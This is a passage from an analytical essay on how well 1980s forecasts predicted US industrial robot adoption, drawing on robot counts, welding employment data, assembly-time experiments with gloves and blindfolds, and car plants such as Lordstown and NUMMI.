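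At two jobs per robot, 37,000 robots would have displaced 74,000 jobs, equal to about 0.7% of the operatives and labourers in 1980. Hunt and Hunt had forecast 1 to 2%. They claimed only to have the order of magnitude right, and they did if the two-jobs rule was roughly correct. It was too early in 1991 to judge Ayres and Miller's main estimate, because only half of its twenty years had passed.

The forecast went wrong only late in the period it covered. According to *Robots* (1987), a newsletter from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the industry shipped 3,060 robots in 1983 and 6,219 in 1986. Shipments from 1983 through 1986 total 20,625, which would bring the stock to roughly 27,500, ignoring exports and scrapped machines. If the stock had grown at a steady rate from 1982 towards Hunt and Hunt's forecast, it would have reached about 18,600 by the end of 1986 on the low path and 26,300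 on the high one. Someone checking the forecast at the start of 1987 could easily have concluded that the high figure was coming true.

Demand for robots then slumped. The Chicago Fed attributed this to lower capital spending by American carmakers, which were having trouble with the new equipment. It also reported that unforeseen problems in getting robots running had often reduced the productivity gains. The Associated Press reported that GMFanuc, the country's largest robot seller, lost $90 million in orders from carmakers, who blamed slow sales and a shortage of cash.

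According to BXA's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, a US Commerce Department study, shipments of American-made robots fell from $225.5 million in 1984 to under $150.6 million in 1989, while imports rose from $88.4 million to $181.4 million. Much of the business had gone abroad, so the fall in American production overstates how weak demand was. But shipments and imports together rose only from about $314 million to $332 million in those five years, while Hunt and Hunt's forecast required the number of robots to grow by roughly 30 to 40% every year.

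Hunt and Hunt had anticipated many of these problems but underestimated how much they would matter. They had warned that robots took longer than expected to start up, that sales would suffer in recessions and that buyers lacked trained staff.

Japan had 176,000 robots in 1991, nearly five times as many as the United States. Part of the gap may come from counting simpler machines, which the Chicago Fed said were common in Japanese factories. But using the American definition for both countries, Ayres and Miller found that Japan already had nearly three times as many robots at the start of 1981. American firms bought Japanese robots, so differences in what robots could do are unlikely to explain the gap. BXA cited cheaper and more plentiful factory labour in the United States, union opposition and older machinery that was hard to combine with robots.

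### Which work the robots did

Hunt and Hunt also forecast that by 1990 machine loading would be the most common application, followed by assembly and then welding. At the end of 1982, welding was clearly first. The table compares their forecast with the 1982 count in *Programmable Automation Industries* and counts casting robots under machine loading, as Hunt and Hunt did. The last column gives the share of the 37,000 robots that each application would have needed to reach Hunt and Hunt's lowest figure for it.

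| Application | Share of US robots, end of 1982 | Forecast share, 1990 | Share of 37,000 needed to reach the lowest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine loading | 31% | 42–45% | 61% |
| Assembly | 1% | 18–24% | 25% |
| Welding | 39% | 14–17% | 24% |
| Painting | 8% | 8–10% | 14% |
| Other, mainly materials handling | 21% | 9–12% | 12% |

The last column adds up to about 135%, so at least one of the five forecasts must have been too high. The most likely one is machine loading, which would have had to account for 61% of all robots, far more than its share in 1982 and more than Hunt and Hunt expected. The number of machine-loading robots almost certainly fell short of the forecast, even if they did become the most common kind.

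Early sales make it doubtful that they did. Machines for loading and unloading made up 18% of American producers' domestic shipments in 1979 but only 7% in 1983, by the producers' projection for that year. Welding robots fell from 41% to 21% of shipments, which is the direction Hunt and Hunt expected. Assembly and materials-handling robots rose from 26% to 38%, but the statistics combine the two, so they don't show whether assembly was growing rapidly. They also cover only the first year of the forecast period.

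The evidence on assembly in car plants is a little better. Hunt and Hunt's low and high forecasts both had more robots doing assembly than welding in car plants by 1990. In 1987 the Chicago Fed wrote that the car industry had widely adopted robots for painting and welding and, "to a lesser degree", for assembly. A few years later BXA listed the industry's main uses as welding, painting and material handling. Neither source gives robot counts, but both suggest that assembly was still behind welding. The error probably came from the carmakers' own plans, which Hunt and Hunt said had strongly influenced their figures for car plants. General Motors planned to install about three quarters of its assembly robots after 1985, when the technology was supposed to be ready.

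The welding forecast may well have been right, by luck. Welding robots made up 32% of shipments from 1979 to 1983. If they made up between 24 and 38% of the 37,000, their number was within the forecast range of 8,700 to 14,100. In that case, Hunt and Hunt's overestimate of the total number of robots offset their underestimate of the share that would weld.

### Almost every operative job by 2025

Ayres and Miller's remark about 2025 was more an aside than a forecast, and "conceivable" is a very weak claim. Now that the year has passed, though, the remark can be checked against the number of welders. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, manufacturing employed about 279,000 welders in 2024, 30% fewer than the 400,629 welders and flamecutters of 1980. The true fall is probably somewhat larger, because the newer category includes solderers and brazers, but it is still far from the disappearance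 of almost all the jobs.

The 30% is close to the 27% of welding jobs that Ayres and Miller's respondents thought simple robots could do. But imports, demand for welded metal and other improvements in welding also affected the number of jobs, so the match doesn't show that the estimate was right. Other operative occupations could have fared quite differently. Still, welders were among the workers Ayres and Miller thought most exposed, so the survival of so many welding jobs is strong evidence that the remark does not describe manufacturing as a whole.

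### What the finer detail added

Hunt and Hunt did better even though they divided work more coarsely. Their forecast had only ten parts (five applications in two groups of industries), while Ayres and Miller asked about 32 occupations. Dividing work by application had the advantage of matching what firms buy. Factories order painting robots, for example, and these can be counted.

Hunt and Hunt expected robots to displace 4 to 7% of welders, while Ayres and Miller's respondents said that robots could do 27% of the jobs. Hunt and Hunt's figure was lower because it was based on how many robots firms would install by 1990. Dividing the occupation more finely would not explain the gap. About one manufacturing welder in ten worked in the car industry. If simple robots could do 60% of the welding jobs there, they would have to be able to do about 23% of the jobs elsewhere for the overall figure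 to be 27%. A finer division would show this difference between industries, but the average would still be 27% unless respondents gave different answers when they considered the parts separately.

In *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, another chapter of its 1984 study, the Office of Technology Assessment compared the two forecasts. It reported Ayres and Miller's estimate that robots could potentially replace about 93,000 to 169,000 welders. If each robot replaced two workers, even the low estimate would require 46,500 welding robots, more than the total number of robots of all kinds in the United States in 1991.

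Detailed forecasts did help to show where the effects would fall. An average of 1 to 2% for all operatives and labourers hides the forecast that robots would take 27 to 37% of painting jobs in car plants. The Office of Technology Assessment also expected robots to displace spot welders in the car industry sooner than welders in the aircraft industry, who more often did arc welding. It doubted that robots would ever weld well enough to replace a large proportion of arc welders. Hunt and Hunt were less sure how robot sales would divide between industries, and said the car industry's share would depend on that industry's economic conditions. After carmakers cut their orders, GMFanuc's sales to other industries grew from 10–15% of its business to 40%.

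The detail had a drawback, though. To forecast assembly robots separately, Hunt and Hunt had to rely on the people who knew most about assembly, and those people were planning a great many robots for it. A forecast of only the total number of robots would not have needed General Motors' assembly plan.

Sales figures were useful mainly for ruling out implausible forecasts. Other writers had predicted 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, but Hunt and Hunt noted that even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots. Ten technicians for each robot is absurd, but this is only apparent once someone estimates the number of robots. The payback rule and the shortage of engineers gave Hunt and Hunt reasons to go below the trade forecasts, which improved the low end of their range. Their high end was still 100,000, the same as the trade association's. Because their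 forecast had a fixed date, people could find out by 1991 that it was too high, though the date did not make it more accurate.

A much cruder method, applying the growth rates of earlier technologies to robots, would have come closer. Hunt and Hunt gave two such rates in their first chapter to show that new production technology spreads slowly. The number of computers in the United States grew by about 25% a year in the 1960s and 1970s. If robots had grown at that rate from the end of 1982, there would have been about 41,000 of them by the end of 1990. Numerically controlled machine tools, which follow programmed instructions to cut metal, are the machines most similar to robots. Their number grew by 12 to 15% a year, which would have given 17,000 to 21,000 robots. The 37,000 reported in 1991 lies between the two results. Neither calculation uses any information about welding, painting or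 assembly.

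## Welding: one occupation, several rates of automation

Machines did more than 90% of the body welding at one General Motors plant in 1970, but more than 400,000 people in the United States still welded mainly by hand in 2025. A forecaster could go wrong by taking either figure to describe the whole trade, because welders do many kinds of work. They join car bodies, make long runs of identical parts, build railings in batches of ten, and repair pipes and brackets wherever they are.

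### What a machine has to do

A welding machine has to find the joint, handle any gap in it, reach it with the right tool and control the heat, and someone then has to check the weld. Human welders do several of these tasks at once. *Welding, Soldering, and Brazing Workers*, an entry in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' career handbook from about 2008, describes welders who notice problems as they work and adjust the speed, voltage, current or rod feed.

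Spot welding is easier to mechanise than arc welding. Two copper electrodes press overlapping metal sheets together and pass a current through them, which melts a small spot between the sheets. The pressure closes small gaps, and the spot can usually be a millimetre or so off target without harm. In arc welding, the torch has to follow the whole length of a seam. An error of a millimetre may put most of the metal on one side of the joint, and settings that suit a narrow gap can burn a hole where the gap widens.

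Factories solve many of these problems before the machine starts. They use fixtures, which are frames that clamp each part in the same position, and they buy or make parts that vary very little. The table shows how available fixtures and uniform parts are in four kinds of work.

| Problem | Car bodies | Repeated arc welding | Small batches | Site and repair work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the joint | Fixtures hold every body in the same place | Fixtures do most of it and sensors correct the rest | Someone sets up each new batch | Easy on a new pipeline, hard on a broken bracket |
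| Gaps | Electrodes squeeze the sheets together | Accurate parts keep gaps small | Gaps vary with cutting and fitting | Gaps vary with alignment, wear and damage |
| Reach | Designers leave room for the welding gun | A turntable can present the seam to the torch | The welder turns the part or walks round it | The welder may have to climb or crawl |
| Heat | Preset current and time | Settings tested on the first few parts | The welder adjusts by eye | Position, wind and cold change what works |
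| Inspection | Samples from thousands of identical welds | Samples and fixed checks | Mostly piece by piece | Often every critical weld |

### Car bodies

The first robot on an assembly line was a Unimate that General Motors installed in Trenton, New Jersey, in 1961 to unload a die-casting press, according to The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. By the end of the decade, robots were also welding car bodies. When the General Motors plant at Lordstown, Ohio, reopened in 1970 to build the Chevrolet Vega, machines did more than 90% of its body welding operations, compared with 20 to 40% at traditional plants, according to Assembly Magazine.

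Lordstown had 75 automatic welding devices, including 26 Unimate robots that made about 20 spot welds each. If every car passed every robot, they made about 520 welds per car. The line could produce over 100 cars an hour, which left each robot at most 36 seconds for its 20 welds, or less than two seconds per weld, including movement between welds. The robots placed welds to within a sixteenth of an inch (1.6 mm), which is accurate enough for many spot welds but not for many arc-welded seams. The number of robots is uncertain, because Assembly Magazine elsewhere gives the Lordstown order as 66.

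On the lower count, about two thirds of the devices weren't robots. Car plants had long used machines that made a fixed set of welds on one model, which helps to explain how traditional plants had already automated 20 to 40% of the work. Counting only robots would have missed most of this automation. Robots had the advantage that a plant could reprogram them for a new model instead of scrapping them.

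Toyota started using welding robots in 1971, when demand for cars was rising and workers were scarce. According to the Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology's *Body Welding in the 1970s*, the company adopted robots faster after the 1979 oil crisis and eventually automated most of its welding lines. So even a large company with identical parts and a shortage of workers took about eight years to get from its first robots to rapid adoption.

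The size of the car industry limited the effect on the whole occupation. The industry had about 41,000 welders in 1980, roughly 8% of the national total. If robots had taken all those jobs, the number of American welders would have fallen by less than it can in a bad recession.

### Arc welding of repeated parts

A robot that arc-welds a bracket needs either a very accurate bracket or some way to find the seam. Manufacturers developed several ways to find it, and robots that could follow a seam were on sale in the 1980s. In touch sensing, the robot taps the part with its welding wire before it starts and shifts its stored path to match. In through-arc sensing, the torch weaves from side to side while it welds. The current rises as the wire gets closer to the metal, so a higher current on the left than on the right means the torch has drifted left, and the controller moves it back. This works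 well in a corner or a deep groove but poorly on thin overlapping sheets, where there is no wall to detect. Other systems shine a laser line across the joint and find the seam from the bend in the line.

A robot that can find the seam must also adjust its speed, wire feed or weaving pattern to fill the gap as its width changes, and some gaps are too wide for any setting. A factory that makes enough parts can often solve this problem more cheaply by cutting them more accurately.

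In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment expected better sensors and machine vision to make arc welding practical for robots during the decade. Besides doubting the quality of robots' welds, it cautioned in *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* that people might be cheaper because much arc welding was not mass production. The economic reason has held up better. Robots now arc-weld seat frames, exhausts and suspension parts for cars in huge numbers, so weld quality can't be a general barrier. The main difference between these parts and the railing shop's frames is the number of identical copies made.

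The office also expected people to keep setting up, supervising, inspecting and retouching automated welds. Employment figures give a rough idea of how many Americans did this kind of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1992) counted 427,000 welders, cutters and welding machine operators in 1990. About a quarter of them, or around 107,000, were machine operators, all in manufacturing. The country had only about 37,000 robots of all kinds at the time, so most of these operators must have run simpler machines, which forecasts of robot numbers left out.

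### Small batches

For a small shop, whether a robot can make the weld often matters less than how many times it will make it. Suppose a part takes *h* minutes of a welder's time by hand. With a robot, someone still spends *r* minutes on each part, loading it, unloading it and touching up the weld, and each new batch needs *S* minutes of set-up. The robot saves labour only if the batch has more than

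*n* = *S* / (*h* − *r*)

parts. In an invented example, a frame takes 10 minutes by hand and 4 minutes of attention with a robot, and set-up takes three hours. The robot starts to save labour after 180/6, or 30, frames. The price of the robot is extra.

A long run spreads the set-up time over more parts, but variation makes every part take longer. If the frames fit badly and someone has to spend five more minutes correcting each one, *r* rises to 9 and the break-even batch grows from 30 frames to 180. If the corrections take six minutes or more, the robot saves no labour, however long the run.

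Since the late 2010s, manufacturers have promoted collaborative robots for this market. These are light arms that stop when they bump into a person, and a welder can program one by moving the torch by hand to the start and end of each seam. They mainly reduce *S*. If set-up falls from three hours to 30 minutes, the break-even batch in the example falls from 30 frames to 5. Badly fitting frames raise it back to 30, which cancels the gain from easier programming. Set-up also includes designing and building the fixture, which someone still has to do. The first Unimate took only about an hour to program, but small shops were slow to buy one. Repeat orders need less set-up because the shop can keep both the program and the fixture.

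Maintenance may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The Office of Technology Assessment visited a maker of shoe-manufacturing machinery that had installed a single welding robot in an old plant and trained its electrician to repair it. But a car manufacturer with a large automated welding system had to hire several repair workers.

Employment figures show no sharp fall in welding jobs since collaborative robots arrived. The number of men employed full time as welders, who make up nearly all full-time welding employees, rose slightly from 483,000 in 2024 to 488,000 in 2025, according to a household survey series on the data site FRED. These figures are weak evidence about robot adoption, because a shop may use a robot to take more orders or buy one when it can't replace a retired welder.

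### Pipes, steel frames and repairs

Repairs away from the factory are usually the hardest welding work to automate. On the scaffold, the railing-shop welder may never see the same joint twice. She has to find out how far a crack runs, grind off the paint and rust, decide whether the bracket is worth saving, and then weld in whatever position she can reach.

A new pipeline is also outdoors, but it has long been suitable for machines because its joints are nearly the same shape. With twelve-metre pipes, a kilometre has about 83 joints, and the contractor can machine the pipe ends to fit. An orbital welding machine clamps round a pipe or tube and carries the electrode around the joint. Gravity pulls the molten metal into the joint at the top and out of it at the bottom, so the machine changes its settings as it goes round. On large pipelines, contractors use carriages that run along a band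 fixed to the pipe.

Shipyards use both highly automated welding and welding done by hand. A yard can weld stiffeners to flat steel panels with machines that travel along long, straight seams. Later, a welder may have to crawl through an opening into a closed section of the hull to reach a short seam behind a pipe. The machine operator and the welder in the hull may have the same job title.

Builders can also move a weld to a fabricating shop, where it is easier to automate, or eliminate it by using a bolt. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, structural steel normally reached American building sites already cut and drilled, after shop workers had done much of the welding. On site, ironworkers lifted each piece, bolted it temporarily, checked its alignment and then bolted or welded it permanently. Ironworkers have their own occupational category, with about 92,000 jobs in 1990, so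 a robot that welded steel columns on site could displace them without changing the number of workers classified as welders.

### American welding jobs since 1979

No official series covers the whole period with the same definitions, so the table combines the Bureau's published figures for all industries. The 1990 split uses the Bureau's rounded shares, and the 2024 total is the sum of the figures for the two occupations.

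| Year | All welding jobs | Mainly hand welders | Machine operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 548,000 | – | – |
| 1982 | 490,000 | – | – |
| 1990 | 427,000 | about 320,000 | about 107,000 |
| 1994 | 416,000 | – | – |
| 2000 | – | – | 69,670 |
| 2006 | 462,000 | 409,000 | 53,000 |
| 2010 | – | 337,300 | – |
| 2024 | 496,200 | 457,300 | 38,900 |
| 2025 | – | 437,700 | – |

Total welding employment was about the same in 2024 as in 1982, but between 1990 and 2024 the number of machine operators fell by more than 60% while the number of hand welders rose by more than 40%. The hand category now includes solderers and brazers, which accounts for part of the rise. The operators' category changed too, but the *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* include people who run robots and laser cutters in it, so the fall is probably not just due to a narrower definition.

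The Bureau did not predict this. In 1992 it expected robots to reduce the number of manual welders in manufacturing and increase the number of machine operators. A few years later, a careers text on the website of the American Welding Society, the trade's professional body, contained a prediction that automated systems would reduce the number of operators as well. The later prediction was right about operators, perhaps because one person can look after several robots, and because machines took over some of the loading. The Bureau was wrong again in its 2008 handbook, where it considered automation less of a threat to welders and machine operators than to other manufacturing workers, and projected 3% more operators by 2016. By 2024 there were 27% fewer than in 2006.

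As a forecast of job losses, Frey and Osborne's scores put hand welders and machine operators in the wrong order. Hand welders scored 0.94 and machine operators 0.61, but hand welders' jobs grew by 30% between 2010 and 2025. This growth does not refute the scores, which were about technical feasibility, and much of the decline in operators' jobs came before the scores were published in 2013. Still, a training college that used the scores to choose between the two occupations would have favoured machine operators, whose jobs declined.

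The official projections continue the same pattern. O*NET OnLine's *Alabama Employment Trends* gives a national projection of 35,400 machine operators in 2034, a fall of 9%. The Bureau expects the number of hand welders to grow by about 2% by 2035. O*NET lists 40,300 openings a year, of which about 1,000 come from growth. Nearly all the rest come from people who retire or change occupation.

### Recessions, imports and shortages

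Automation explains only part of these changes. *Occupational employment projections through 1995* (Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein, 1983) allowed for robots and projected 579,000 to 615,000 welders and flamecutters by 1995. The Bureau economists expected robots to slow the occupation's growth to 21% in their middle projection, compared with 25% for all occupations. In 1994 there were 416,000 welding jobs, at least 163,000 fewer than projected for the following year. Even if every robot in the country in 1991 had replaced two welders, robots would explain less than half of the shortfall.

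Recessions can change employment faster than automation plausibly could. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the same household survey, shows 536,000 full-time welding employees in 2008, 414,000 in 2009 and 551,000 in 2012. Robots did not cause the loss of 122,000 jobs in one year or the recovery over the next three. Such swings also make the measured trend depend on the starting year. Full-time welding employment grew by 23% from 2010 to 2024, but fell by 7% from 2012 to 2024 and by 13% from 2000 to 2024.

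International trade also affected employment. The Office of Technology Assessment reported an estimate that trade supported about 12,000 American jobs connected with motor vehicles and parts in 1964 and eliminated about 64,000 in 1975. These figures cover jobs of all kinds, but imported cars are welded abroad, regardless of how automated American plants are. Manufacturers also replaced some metal parts with plastic. The office concluded that changes in demand generally affected employment far more than technology did. It added that firms tend to automate when business is growing, which makes displacement hard to see in total employment.

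The number of welders in manufacturing has probably fallen by less than 30% since 1980. The 30% figure compares only hand welders in 2024 with a 1980 count that almost certainly includes machine operators. The office's table divides all metalworking operatives into occupations but has no separate line for welding machine operators, and its "all other" line has only 15,198 people. Counting the 38,900 machine operators in 2024 as well, nearly all of whom probably work in manufacturing, reduces the fall to about 21%.

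Employers complained that they could not find welders. The Fabricator's *Feeling the effects of a welder shortage*, from around 2000, reported excellent prospects for skilled welders but a fear that car production would fall. Full-time welding employment dropped by 19% between 2000 and 2002. The 2008 handbook reported that welders who had lost jobs in the car industry were finding work in oil and gas, though some had to move. Such job changes help explain how automation in one setting can leave the national number of welders almost unchanged, even when some welders lose their jobs.

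Shortages can also speed up adoption, as they did at Toyota, and robots that fill vacancies displace few people. But the size of the current American shortage is hard to judge. The American Welding Society's *Where Are the Welders?* (2025) puts the workforce at 771,000 and estimates that the country will need 320,500 new welders by 2029. That is about 80,000 a year, nearly twice the official number of openings for hand welders and machine operators combined. The society's workforce figure is also more than 50% higher than the official one, probably because it includes people who weld in other occupations. The society has an interest in people training as welders.

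### Whether "weld" was a fine enough unit

A forecaster who visited Lordstown in 1970 could have seen robots welding and correctly marked the task "weld" as automatable. But that label would have been of little use, because it would have covered both the car body, which robots were already welding, and the bracket on the scaffold, which still needs a person to weld it more than fifty years later.

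Splitting the task by process is an improvement, because "spot-weld sheet metal" would have pointed towards car plants, where most repeated spot welding was done. But the process itself doesn't determine whether the work is automated. A shop that makes six steel cabinets may still spot-weld them by hand, while a parts factory uses robots to arc-weld thousands of seat frames. Splitting by place has the same weakness, since machines can weld a pipeline in a field but may not be worth setting up for a single gate in a well-equipped workshop.

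Batch size and part variation separate these cases better, but neither occupation titles nor task lists record them. The duties in the Bureau's current handbook entry include reading blueprints, inspecting materials, welding to specification and adjusting the heat, but they don't mention how much the parts vary. Job titles don't help much either. O*NET OnLine lists "Spot Welder", "Mig Welder" and "Certified Welder" as job titles under *Welding, Soldering, and Brazing Machine Setters, Operators, and Tenders*.

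A more useful task description would be "arc-weld 500 identical brackets a week, in a fixture, with gaps under half a millimetre and room for a torch on both sides". An engineer could say whether a machine can do this, and an accountant could estimate whether it would be profitable. If the shop needed only 5 brackets a week, the engineer's answer would be the same, but the accountant's might change. A different gap size could change both answers.

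Nobody collects national data on how many hours welders spend on batches of each size or how much the parts vary, so a forecaster would probably have to survey firms. Industry is a rough substitute. Hunt and Hunt separated car plants from the rest of manufacturing, which captured some of the difference in batch size without measuring it. The Bureau drew a similar distinction in its 1992 text by linking automatic welding to repetitive work on fairly uniform parts and describing construction and repair welding as less routine and harder to automate. This was a better guide to which welding would be automated than any single score for welders, but it did not prevent the mistake about machine operators, because knowing which welds machines will make isn't enough to predict how many people will tend the machines.

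Settings also change. A firm can redesign a frame so that its parts slot together, buy a laser cutter that leaves smaller gaps, or combine several small orders into one long run. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both what a robot could do with the railing shop's current work and what it would cost the shop to make that work more uniform. There may be no way to standardize the repair of a bracket that has cracked on a customer's building.

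## Assembly: from single motions to whole products

In *A Methodology to Predict the Substitutability of Robots for Factory Workers* (1984), Robert Ayres and Steven Miller tried to forecast the automation of assembly, the work of putting finished parts together, from single motions of the hand. They had relied on robot users' opinions in their 1981 survey, but now they timed hand motions with a stopwatch. They reasoned that if people slow down badly when they can't see or feel what they are doing, the work depends heavily on the senses, and a robot to do it will be difficult and expensive to build.

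### Gloves, blindfolds and a stopwatch

*Human Assembly Time Versus Levels of Visual and Tactile Sensory Input* (Miller, 1984) describes experiments in which five people assembled a pencil sharpener, a nut and bolt, a flashlight and a Tinkertoy (a construction toy made of rods and connectors). They also pushed wires and chips into particular holes in a circuit board. They used one thumb and forefinger, much like a simple robot gripper. They saw normally, looked through gauze or wax paper, or wore a blindfold. They worked with bare hands, in thin or thick rubber gloves, or with pieces of tongue depressor taped to the thumb and finger.

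This gave 16 combinations of sight and touch, and each person repeated every task five times under each combination. Miller took each person's median time and averaged the five medians. The table gives some of the results in seconds.

| Task | Normal sight, bare hand | Normal sight, thick glove | Normal sight, wooden splints | Blindfold, bare hand | Blindfold, wooden splints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
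| Nut and bolt | 5.6 | 9.8 | 25.6 | 7.0 | 97.0 |
| Pencil sharpener | 9.8 | 16.2 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 192.8 |
| Flashlight | 14.0 | 24.8 | 33.6 | 28.4 | 149.8 |
| Tinkertoy | 29.0 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 101.4 | 340.0 |
| Wires and chips | 20.0 | 61.0 | 46.0 | could not do it | could not do it |

A blindfold added only 25% to the time people took on the nut and bolt task, but it made the circuit board task impossible. People could get a chip into the board, but not into the right holes. By Ayres's reasoning, the circuit board should have been the hardest of the five tasks to automate.

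The wooden splints gave nearly the opposite order. With normal sight, they made the nut and bolt take 4.6 times as long and the circuit board only 2.3 times as long. With thick gloves, the circuit board again slowed the most, to about three times its normal duration. Miller suggested that stiff splints hold thin parts better than bulky rubber does, which partly makes up for the lost feeling. If so, the slowdown reflects the shape of the gripper as well as the need for touch, and the ranking depends on which sense the experimenter removes and how.

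The times are also imprecise. When people wearing blindfolds and splints assembled the pencil sharpener, their times averaged 192.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 107.5. People were still learning during the five trials. In a second experiment, Miller had two of the devices assembled 13 times, and the medians based on five trials were 10 to 30% higher than those based on 13.

The second experiment varied the number of fingers. With normal sight, using one hand instead of two added 73% to the time for the flashlight, 57% for the Tinkertoy and 43% for the sharpener, but only 4% for the circuit board, the task that depended most on sight.

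Miller also replayed the videotapes and timed single motions, using a standard industrial classification called Methods-Time Measurement. He had only a stopwatch and an ordinary television, so he sorted the changes into broad bands.

| Motion | Effect of losing touch | Effect of losing sight |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Almost none | Small, but large for very small objects |
| Grasp | Large with splints, or with thick gloves on thin parts | Small for separate, larger objects if some touch remains |
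| Position, loose fit (battery into flashlight) | Small | Small if some touch remains |
| Position, exact fit (wire into circuit board) | Large for alignment with splints, and larger when blindfolded | Large even with bare hands |
| Turn | Large with splints | Small if some touch remains |
| Release | Almost none | Almost none |

### Why inserting a part is harder than carrying it

The battery had 0.150 inches (3.8 mm) of play in the flashlight, so people could push it in without looking. The sharpener had 0.01 inches (0.25 mm) of play in its base, and the wires had less. With a tighter fit, a smaller error in position causes a collision.

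An ordinary robot follows its programmed path whatever it touches. If a hole is a distance *e* from where the program expects it, and the arm and part together have a sideways stiffness *k*, the part presses against the edge with a force of roughly

*F* = *k* × *e*.

A hypothetical stiffness of 200 newtons per millimetre and an error of 0.3 mm would produce a force of 60 newtons, about the weight of six kilograms, which could easily bend a chip's leg. A tilted peg can also wedge in its hole, and pushing harder then makes the jam worse.

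One solution is force control. According to Assembly Magazine, a sensor on the robot measures contact forces, and the robot changes its path or speed in response. Engineers can also fit a springy wrist that lets the part slide into place, or bevel the edge of the hole to guide the part in. *Sensor-based robotic assembly systems* describes another approach from Carnegie-Mellon in the early 1980s, where researchers used cameras to find and turn electronic components and touch sensors to help insert them.

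Robot makers now have standard tests for assembly. The US standards agency NIST has designed boards on which robots insert pegs, mesh gears and plug in electrical connectors. Industrial Assembly Taskboard's *Task Descriptions* cautions that industrial fits are often much tighter and more complicated than those in the peg-in-hole tests common in academic robotics.

Other parts are difficult because they bend. A robot can store the shape of a steel bracket, but a cable or rubber seal changes shape as soon as the gripper picks it up. Product variants also make assembly harder to automate. Ten optional features allow 1,024 versions of a car, and some of them need different parts at the same point on the line.

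Small failure rates also compound. If each of *n* operations succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance of finishing without an error is *pⁿ*. A robot that succeeds 99.5% of the time would complete 100 operations without an error only about 61% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they usually notice a dropped screw and pick up another. A robot that scores very well on a single operation can still need someone beside it all day. NIST has proposed recording both completion time and probability of success, for single operations and for whole assemblies.

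### Circuit boards

Miller's blindfolded subjects failed completely at the circuit-board task, but factories automated it more thoroughly than perhaps any other kind of assembly, mostly by changing the parts.

In 1984 most components still had metal legs that went through holes in the board, as in the experiment. Suppliers packed standard chips and resistors in tubes or on tape, all facing the same way, so machines could already insert them without having to search a box for each part or work out which way round it was.

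In the 1980s and 1990s manufacturers moved most components to surface mounting, which doesn't need the holes. A printer spreads solder paste on flat metal pads. A placement machine picks each component off a tape with a vacuum nozzle, checks its position with a camera and sets it down on the pads. The board then passes through an oven, which melts the solder. Surface tension in the molten solder pulls small components into line, correcting slight placement errors.

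The task thus changed from inserting each component exactly to placing it on a flat surface. Fast machines now place tens of thousands of components an hour, many of them too small for a person to place reliably. People still insert some large connectors and transformers by hand.

Standard parts made this possible. A resistor for a radio can be identical to one for a washing machine, so suppliers could put billions of components on the same kinds of tape. Few mechanical products share parts on that scale. A forecaster who only watched people insert chips could have learned how much the job depended on sight, but not that the industry was about to agree on new packaging and eliminate the mounting holes in circuit boards.

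The evidence is against the 1984 method's ranking of whole tasks, but it amounts to one clear case. Nobody kept records of how factories later automated flashlights or pencil sharpeners. The 4% result for one-handed work would have suggested the right answer, since a task that barely needs a second hand suits a machine with one nozzle, but it is easy to pick the successful measure in hindsight. The results for single motions have held up better. Robots were carrying parts and dropping them loosely into place early on, while aligning tight fits needed sensors, special tools or a change to the part.

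### Products with fewer parts

Companies can also cut assembly work by designing products with fewer parts. From the late 1970s, the engineers Geoffrey Boothroyd and Peter Dewhurst developed a method called design for assembly. The designer asks whether each part has to move relative to its neighbours, be made of a different material, or be separate so that people can fit or remove other parts. If none of these applies, the designer tries to merge it with another part.

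The method scores a design by comparing an ideal assembly time with the estimated one:

*E* = 3*N* / *T*,

where *N* is the smallest number of parts that the questions allow, *T* is the estimated assembly time in seconds, and three seconds is the time for an easy part. Suppose a pump has 20 parts, takes 160 seconds to assemble and could have as few as six. Its score is 18/160, or 11%. If a redesign leaves eight parts and 40 seconds of work, the score rises to 45%. Three quarters of the labour has gone, and the company hasn't bought a robot.

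IBM designed its Proprinter, a desktop printer launched in 1985, so that robots could assemble it. The parts snapped together without screws, which also made the printer easy to assemble by hand. A person could do it in about three minutes, compared with about half an hour for a competing Japanese model. That left very little labour for a robot to save, which weakened the case for buying robots.

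This is a problem for task-level forecasts, because they usually start from a list of what workers do now. A forecaster in 1980 might have studied how soon robots could drive the screws in a printer, but the Proprinter's designers eliminated that task by removing the screws.

### Car bodies and final assembly

A car plant welds the body, paints it, and then fits everything else, from wiring and carpets to seats, in final assembly. Womack, Jones and Roos compared plants around the world in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), which was based on research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In their regional averages for 1989, machines did 76 to 86% of welding steps but only 1 to 3% of final assembly steps.

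A car's body consists of stiff panels that fixtures can hold. In final assembly, workers push a soft wiring harness through openings, press rubber seals round doors and climb inside to connect plugs. The parts also vary with the options each customer ordered. Robots do fit windscreens in many plants, but a windscreen is heavy and rigid, and it goes in from outside.

Someone who predicted in 1970 that robots would "assemble cars" would have been right about welding the body but wrong about final assembly. Frey and Osborne's single score for team assemblers has the same problem, because the title covers both car plant workers and people who put together furniture. Hunt and Hunt did separate assembly from welding, but carmakers' plans probably led them to expect too many assembly robots.

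General Motors tried to automate much more than the body. Its Detroit-Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 with about 260 robots for welding, painting and assembly, and driverless carts to move parts. Journalists later described painting robots that sprayed each other and carts that stood still while technicians looked for software faults. The plant ran far below its planned speed for at least a year, and the company scaled back its robot orders for other plants. General Motors had tried to install, all at once, something close to computer-integrated manufacturing, in which linked computers control a factory's machines. Ayres and Funk (1989), in *The Role of Machine Sensing in CIM*, wrote that this was still a future objective.

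General Motors also had a joint venture with Toyota, NUMMI, in Fremont, California, which used an old factory, a modest number of robots and Toyota's methods of organising work. Womack and colleagues found that NUMMI needed 19 hours of labour to assemble a car, after adjusting for differences between models, while the General Motors plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31. The comparison shows that a company could save a great deal of labour without automating final assembly, though it doesn't measure what went wrong at Hamtramck, because Framingham was an old plant.

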